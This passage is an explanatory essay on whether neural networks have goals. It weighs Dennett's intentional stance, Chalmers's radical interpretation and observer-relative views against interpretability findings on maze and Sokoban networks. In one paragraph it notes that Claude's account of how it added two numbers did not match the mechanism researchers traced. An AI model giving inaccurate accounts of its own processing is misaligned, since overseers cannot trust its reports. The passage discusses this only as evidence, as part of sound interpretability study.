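The governor is a poorer comparison for the Sokoban network's plan. The governor's arms respond to the engine's current speed, but the route channels correspond to pushes that haven't happened and may never happen. These pushes can't be causing the activations, so the channels aren't simply detecting them. Someone who favours van Gelder's approach could still correctly describe the plan as a pattern of activity that spreads, competes and settles, which is close to the analysis of the weights. But that description doesn't explain why changing an activation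 at a particular square sends a box to the left, unless it also mentions what the activation stands for.

### Goals as patterns in behaviour

According to Dennett, we can ascribe a goal to a system without finding it inside. *The Intentional Stance* (1987) distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. We can apply the laws of physics, assume that it will work as designed, or treat it as a rational agent that will do what its beliefs and desires make reasonable. Dennett calls the third the *intentional stance*, and people take it when they play against chess computers because working out the next move from the circuits would be hopeless.

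Dennett doesn't think that goals are therefore fictions. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he argues that a pattern is really there if it allows a description of the data shorter than a complete list, even if the description contains some errors. Two observers can find different patterns in the same data and make different errors, and there may be no further fact about which of them is right.

By this standard, "it goes to the cheese" describes a real pattern in the maze network's behaviour, though in mazes with a fork the description is wrong 28.6% of the time. The formula with three distances is longer but is wrong 17.6% of the time. During training, the cheese was always near the corner, so an observer could have predicted the network's moves about equally well by assuming that it was heading for the cheese or for the corner. The two assumptions give different predictions when the cheese is elsewhere,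 and neither is right in every maze. The effect of straight-line distance is also hard to explain from the intentional stance, since a rational agent would care about the number of steps.

The intentional stance does better with Sokoban. If we assume that the network is trying to solve the puzzle, we can predict that it will abandon a bad plan when researchers stop forcing it on the network. We can even explain why it walks in circles before a risky push. But we can't use the stance to work out which activations to change to make it take another route. Bush and colleagues could change its route only because they had studied the network's internals.

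### Solving for beliefs and desires

Different combinations of belief and desire can often explain the same behaviour. When the maze network goes to the corner, we could say that its goal is to reach the corner, or that its goal is to find the cheese and it mistakenly represents the cheese as being there.

Chalmers relates this problem to *radical interpretation*, a project the philosophers Donald Davidson and David Lewis developed in the 1970s. Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out someone's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour. Lewis allowed the interpreter to use all the physical facts about the person. Researchers who study a network are in the position Lewis imagined, because they can record every activation.

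The maze network's route leaves open whether the network misrepresents the cheese's location. The cheese channels provide evidence against this, because they mark the cheese's actual position when it is far from the corner. The evidence isn't conclusive, since other parts of the network also seem to track the cheese and might mark a different position.

In an August 2026 report, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ascribed a motive to AI agents based on their behaviour and written reasoning. This is all behavioural evidence, because the agents also produced the reasoning. Written reasoning may be better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, since an agent's later actions can depend on what it has written. But Claude's description of how it added two numbers didn't match the method that Lindsey and colleagues traced, so written reasoning also needs checking against what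 happens inside the network.

Chalmers's long-term aim is *thought logging*, which means recording all the most relevant propositional attitudes in a system over time. For the Sokoban network, an entry in the log might read "this box will move left from here". That entry could express an intention to push the box or a prediction that the box will be pushed. The edits favour intention, because changing the state changes what the network does, but a prediction could have the same effect if the network used it to choose its moves.

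Chalmers accepts that ordinary terms such as "belief" and "desire" may need replacing. He proposes generalised propositional attitudes, which include map-like representations and the simple states of a thermostat, and don't require a mind. This makes his programme easier to apply to the maze network, whose channels are more like a map than a sentence. It also makes goals easier to find, since even a thermostat counts as having them. Finding a goal in this broad sense doesn't show that the system searches for ways to achieve it, which Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires.

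### Goals that depend on the observer

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) denies that anyone can measure objectively whether a system is directed towards a goal. It argues that a measurement shows only how well the system fits the model the observer has chosen.

One measure they criticise, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, counts a system as directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues the goal optimally. A mouse that always turns towards the cheese scores higher than one that turns at random. But if there is no cheese in the maze, every choice is equally good for reaching cheese, so a mouse searching for cheese and one wandering about both score zero. Mini and colleagues' edits to a network's activations worked in mazes without cheese, so such experiments can provide evidence where this measure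 can't.

Rajcic and Søgaard's more general objection is that it is unclear how precisely to specify a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may be after this piece, any cheese, any food, or anything yellow. We could distinguish some of these by offering it other things, but there will always be a finer description that we haven't tested. The same is true of the maze network. "Reach the cheese" leaves out the influence of the corner, while "reach the cheese if it is close enough to the corner" sounds more like a summary of what the network does than a goal.

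Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that researchers may fail to find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks don't encode goals directly, because very different weights can serve the same goal.

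This experiment is only weak evidence that a goal can't be found in one particular network. The classifiers couldn't find a code shared by the weights of many networks, and the researchers concede that the kind of classifier they used may be at fault. The Sokoban researchers took an easier approach. They studied activations in one network, found out what they did, and then looked for the same mechanism in others.

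A better argument comes from a 2024 study of mice by El-Gaby and colleagues, which Rajcic and Søgaard cite. The study found that brain cells tracked an animal's progress through a task that could lead to several different goals. An animal guided by such cells could reach a goal without a separate representation of it. If networks work similarly, a search for the state that represents the goal may fail even though the behaviour is plainly goal-directed.

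Rajcic and Søgaard are right that an observer has to choose how to describe a goal, but results can still be matters of fact. A train's speed, for example, is a fact once we choose whether to measure it relative to the ground or to another train. Likewise, an observer chooses to ask whether the maze network seeks cheese, but that choice doesn't affect whether the network turns left at the fork, or whether changing one activation makes it turn right.

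### What the descriptions are good for

We can compare the descriptions by what each one allows someone to predict or change, taking the maze network as the example.

| Task | A goal ascribed from behaviour | An account of what inner states represent | Weights and activations without interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict moves in mazes like those in training | Works well, whether the goal is the cheese or the corner | Adds little | Works if someone runs the network |
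| Predict moves when the cheese is elsewhere | Works partly, and better once someone has studied such mazes | Explains some of the moves | Works, but only one maze at a time |
| Locate a goal inside the network | Can't do this | Locates the cheese's position, but not the goal of reaching it | Includes whatever produces the goal, without identifying it |
| Change where the network goes | Suggests moving the cheese | Shows which activations to edit | Gives the result of any edit, but no reason to choose one |

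An account of the Sokoban network's inner states identifies a plan, predicts how the network will behave when someone alters the plan, and helped researchers extend the network to much larger boards. For the rhymes, such an account identifies the word that a line is going to end with, at least in some poems.

Changing where a network goes doesn't necessarily change its goal. Mini and colleagues made the maze network go to an empty square by altering its information about the cheese, so its tendency to approach cheese could have stayed the same. To change the goal, they would have had to make the network pass by cheese that it still represented correctly and go to something else. In Sokoban, this would mean making the network push boxes away from targets while its channels still represented the targets' locations correctly. Retraining could produce both changes by altering the weights, but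 it wouldn't show which weights had originally made the network approach the cheese or the targets.
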